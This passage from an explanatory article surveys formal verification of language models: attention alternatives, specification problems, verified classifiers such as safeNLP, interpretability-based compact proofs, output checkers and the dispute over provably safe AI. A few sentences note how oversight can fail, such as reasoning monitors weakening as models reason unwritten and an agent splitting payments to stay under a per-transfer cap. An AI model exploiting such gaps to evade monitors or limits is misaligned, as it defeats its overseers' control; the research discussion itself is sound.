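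One alternative to softmax is sparsemax, which picks the valid set of weights closest to the scores. Scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 become weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, compared with 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 under softmax. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, and a verifier can ignore any token whose weight stays at zero throughout the allowed range. But its Lipschitz constant is 1, twice that of softmax, so its weights can change more for the same change in scores.

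Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. If a verifier can prove that the same token always scores highest, changes in the scores have no effect on the attention weights. If two tokens can tie, the output may jump, so hard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It also gives gradient descent no signal for adjusting the queries and keys, which makes it hard to train.

Both alternatives still multiply queries by keys and attention weights by values, so replacing only the softmax would leave most of the looseness that Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured in their small test.

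## What can be guaranteed about a large language model?

As of December 2026, nobody can prove that a large language model will never give a harmful answer. The computation is far too large for current verifiers, and nobody has stated what the model should do in a form that a verifier could use. Tighter bounds, more memory or a redesigned network would help only with the size of the computation. Existing guarantees cover something simpler: a small classifier that reads a transformer's output, a tiny model whose mechanism is understood, or a program that checks a language model's output.

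### Size and specification

Verification is harder to scale to a model that writes text than to one that classifies. A classifier runs once per input, but a 200-token answer takes 200 runs, and the token chosen in each run becomes part of the next input. If the bounds leave two possible tokens at every step, there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, continuations to check. Verifiers have proved properties of vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters and of single attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, and *ZonoGPT* is only a step towards verifying whole GPT models.

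A separate problem is that large language models lack a specification to verify. For an image classifier, the specification is that the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere within a radius ε of the image. A person labels the image once, and the rest is calculation. This specification assumes that no change within the radius alters what the picture shows, which is usually true when ε is small.

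The requirement "this answer is not harmful" can't be written down simply. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks whether it is safe to take certain painkillers with a glass of wine. The right answer depends on the drug, the dose and the patient, so a specification would have to include medical facts as well as a definition of harm. It would also have to cover the practically endless ways users can phrase the question.

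One workaround is to train a second network to score answers for harm, then prove that the score stays below a threshold. Ladner and colleagues report that the verification contest's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe properties that involve several networks, which the old version couldn't. But if the scoring network rates a dangerous answer as safe, the verifier may certify a model that gives this answer.

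Some properties of language models are easy to state formally. For example, a classifier's label should stay the same under a given list of synonym swaps, which randomized smoothing can certify. Such properties limit how the output changes, but they don't establish that the original output was right.

### A small classifier behind a large encoder

Casadio and colleagues avoid the size problem by verifying only the last step of a system. One of their examples is a chatbot that must tell users it isn't human when they ask, as recent EU legislation requires. To do this, the chatbot first has to recognize the question.

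Their benchmark, safeNLP, contains one classifier for this task and one for medical queries. Sentence-BERT, a transformer, turns each sentence into a vector, and the classifier takes 30-dimensional vectors as input. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, positive and negative, which makes it small enough for exact methods. Casadio and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier, and describe their work as the first to apply a complete verifier to language.

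The region to verify is built from a positive sentence and variations that should keep its meaning: misspellings, changed words and paraphrases written by the language model Vicuna. Sentence-BERT turns them all into vectors, and the region is the smallest box that contains these vectors. The classifier must label every point in the box positive. The variations therefore replace a definition of what to verify. The 2026 contest used 1,080 such boxes, with 20 seconds for each.

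A proof covers every vector in a box, but a new paraphrase of the question may fall outside all the boxes. The boxes also contain few sentences. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, but at most 60 sentences determine where its sides lie, and Casadio and colleagues note that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. This matters because a proof is useful mainly for sentences that nobody has tried yet, since one can simply run the classifier on the others.

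Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built from variations of sentences were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than regions of a fixed size around each sentence. Part of the gain came from the boxes' size and part from their shape. Adversarial training inside the boxes let them prove more, especially when they trained on more sophisticated variations, and didn't reduce the number of new sentences covered.

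A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. When Vicuna rephrased a message asking whether the chatbot was human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence's vector lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. Such mistakes are hard to find because nobody can run the encoder backwards to list the sentences in a box.

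Ladner and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. For the disclosure question, this could give a guarantee about the whole system. Whenever the filter recognizes the question, an ordinary program could return a fixed sentence saying that the user is talking to a machine, without running the large model. The guarantee would hold for every sentence whose vector falls in a verified box, whatever model is behind the filter. But an attacker could look for a wording that Sentence-BERT maps outside these boxes, and ruling out such wordings would require bounds on the encoder's attention layers.

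### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Most verifiers use a network's weights without an explanation of how the network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find one by reverse-engineering the weights into an algorithm that people can follow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations to shorten proofs about a model. These proofs give lower bounds on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than its robustness around one input.

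Their transformers read four numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. Each has one attention head, 32-dimensional tokens and about 8,300 parameters, with no feed-forward part or layer normalization. The researchers trained 151 of them, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The models use a simple method. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by 3.4. Given 5, 10, 30 and 31, the attention head puts about 77% of its weight on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30. It then copies what it attends to, so the model outputs 31.

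The most obvious proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A shorter proof checks only simpler versions of each input, made only of its largest number, its last number and at most one other. Because attention computes a weighted average, a model that is right on all of these must also be right on the original input. With ten numbers instead of four, the first proof would need about 10¹⁸ runs, while the computation needed for the second grows only with the square of the input's length.

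Other proofs are even shorter because they treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case, or replace the matrix of attention scores with a simpler approximation and bound the error. The table lists the estimated computation for each proof and the average accuracy it guarantees.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
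| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the error | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five points of accuracy. After that, small reductions in computation lower the accuracy a lot.

Part of the loss has the same cause as in interval arithmetic. To bound the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) quickly, a proof can minimize f and g separately, but the two minima may need different values of y. If g depends mostly on y, adding g's average over z to f first tightens the bound, because only the small remainder is then minimized separately. Gross and colleagues knew from their analysis which parts of the model behave like g. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%.

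Gross and colleagues found a more serious obstacle in the way errors combine. The table of scores is a product of four matrices, and its strongest pattern, which depends only on the size of the attended number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Approximating the whole product by this pattern works well, but approximating each matrix separately leaves four small errors, and the proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. The bound on the total error is then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't build up.

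The method has since worked on another small task, combining elements of a mathematical group, such as the group of all reorderings of five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports accuracy guarantees close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the models.

For larger models, writing each proof by hand would take too long. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct one from a crosscoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the activations of every layer from a single list of features. If the reconstruction error after layer l is at most $\varepsilon_l$, then

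$$\varepsilon_l \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $e_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. With a constant of 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound reaches about 41 after twelve layers. In experiments on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for single feed-forward layers but not for the full model. The paper concludes that the procedure isn't yet practical for large models.

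These proofs also need people to work out the mechanism first. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and two of the main industrial teams have moved away from that goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand networks fully to work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

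Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. By one preliminary estimate, about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon.

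Even if Cammarata is right, a proof must also bound everything each neuron does besides its main function. In Gross and colleagues' models, part of the attention scores depends on the numbers' positions. Removing that part didn't lower accuracy, but the proofs still had to account for it.

### Checking the output instead of the weights

A user can sometimes check a result without knowing anything about the model that produced it. If a model sorts a list, a short program can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Both conditions are necessary, since an empty list is also in order. A program can also guarantee that a model of any size follows a required format by blocking every token that would break it.

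The same approach works for code that comes with a proof. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes taking advantage of the fact that proofs are much easier to check than to find. A powerful AI system can search for a program and its proof by any means, and users need to trust only the checker. The verification contest's organizers hope to require proofs that can be checked in the same way.

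Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes replacing the network with verified code. An automated process analyzes a network that has learned to add numbers and writes Python code for the algorithm it finds. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then proves that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers the extracted code, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run that code instead of the network.

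When an agent acts through other software, a guarantee can cover the software that carries out its requests. For example, a payment program can refuse any transfer above $100, regardless of which model sent the request or what hidden instructions were in the model's input. Ordinary software verification can show that the program follows this rule, but the rule itself may be inadequate. Unless it also limits the total, the agent can send a thousand transfers of $99.

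Output checks don't make the model more reliable, since a failed check only replaces a wrong answer with no answer. They also require a rule that a program can apply, and no such rule exists for most conversation. Developers then rely on monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning, but these monitors provide no guarantee. Lindsey warns that they may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

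### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does in the world, not only about its output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

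The verification contest includes small problems of this kind. One benchmark, cersyve, has nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers. The networks include the system's equations of motion, its controller and its safety constraints. A tool must prove that every state in the certified region satisfies the constraints and that the system never leaves this region.

In another benchmark, the task is to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. A small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion replaces the equations of motion. Such a proof applies to a real drone only if the approximation is accurate enough.

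Critics mainly object to this dependence on the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology, claiming that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

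Dalrymple and colleagues' definition addresses part of this criticism. The world model doesn't have to be complete, and where it is uncertain it should, if feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen. Proving that a robot arm stays behind a fence requires modeling the arm's geometry and the limits of its motors, but not biology. The definition helps much less with questions such as whether a new molecule is toxic. A cautious world model would have to allow for toxicity in almost every case. Like a loose bound on attention, it would be sound but of little use, because the verifier would reject nearly everything.

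Supporters also argue that the limited use of formal methods in the past is a poor guide to their future use, because AI will do much of the mathematical work. The success of Vibecheck, the contest verifier written with Claude Code, is some evidence for this. But making proofs easier to find does not answer Dickson's objection, which is about whether the world model is accurate.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model from experience and build a symbolic version of it for a verifier to analyse. It cites earlier methods that can measure how much accuracy the symbolic version loses, but the combined system is still a proposal. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe. Errors in what a system observes, remembers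 or plans can also lead to unsafe decisions, and they can persist when the system updates itself.

In the talk, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. However, the comparison supports a weaker requirement than proof, because drug regulators rely on statistical evidence from trials. For a large language model, statistical evidence is much easier to get than proof, but random tests are weak evidence of how the model handles inputs that an attacker chooses.
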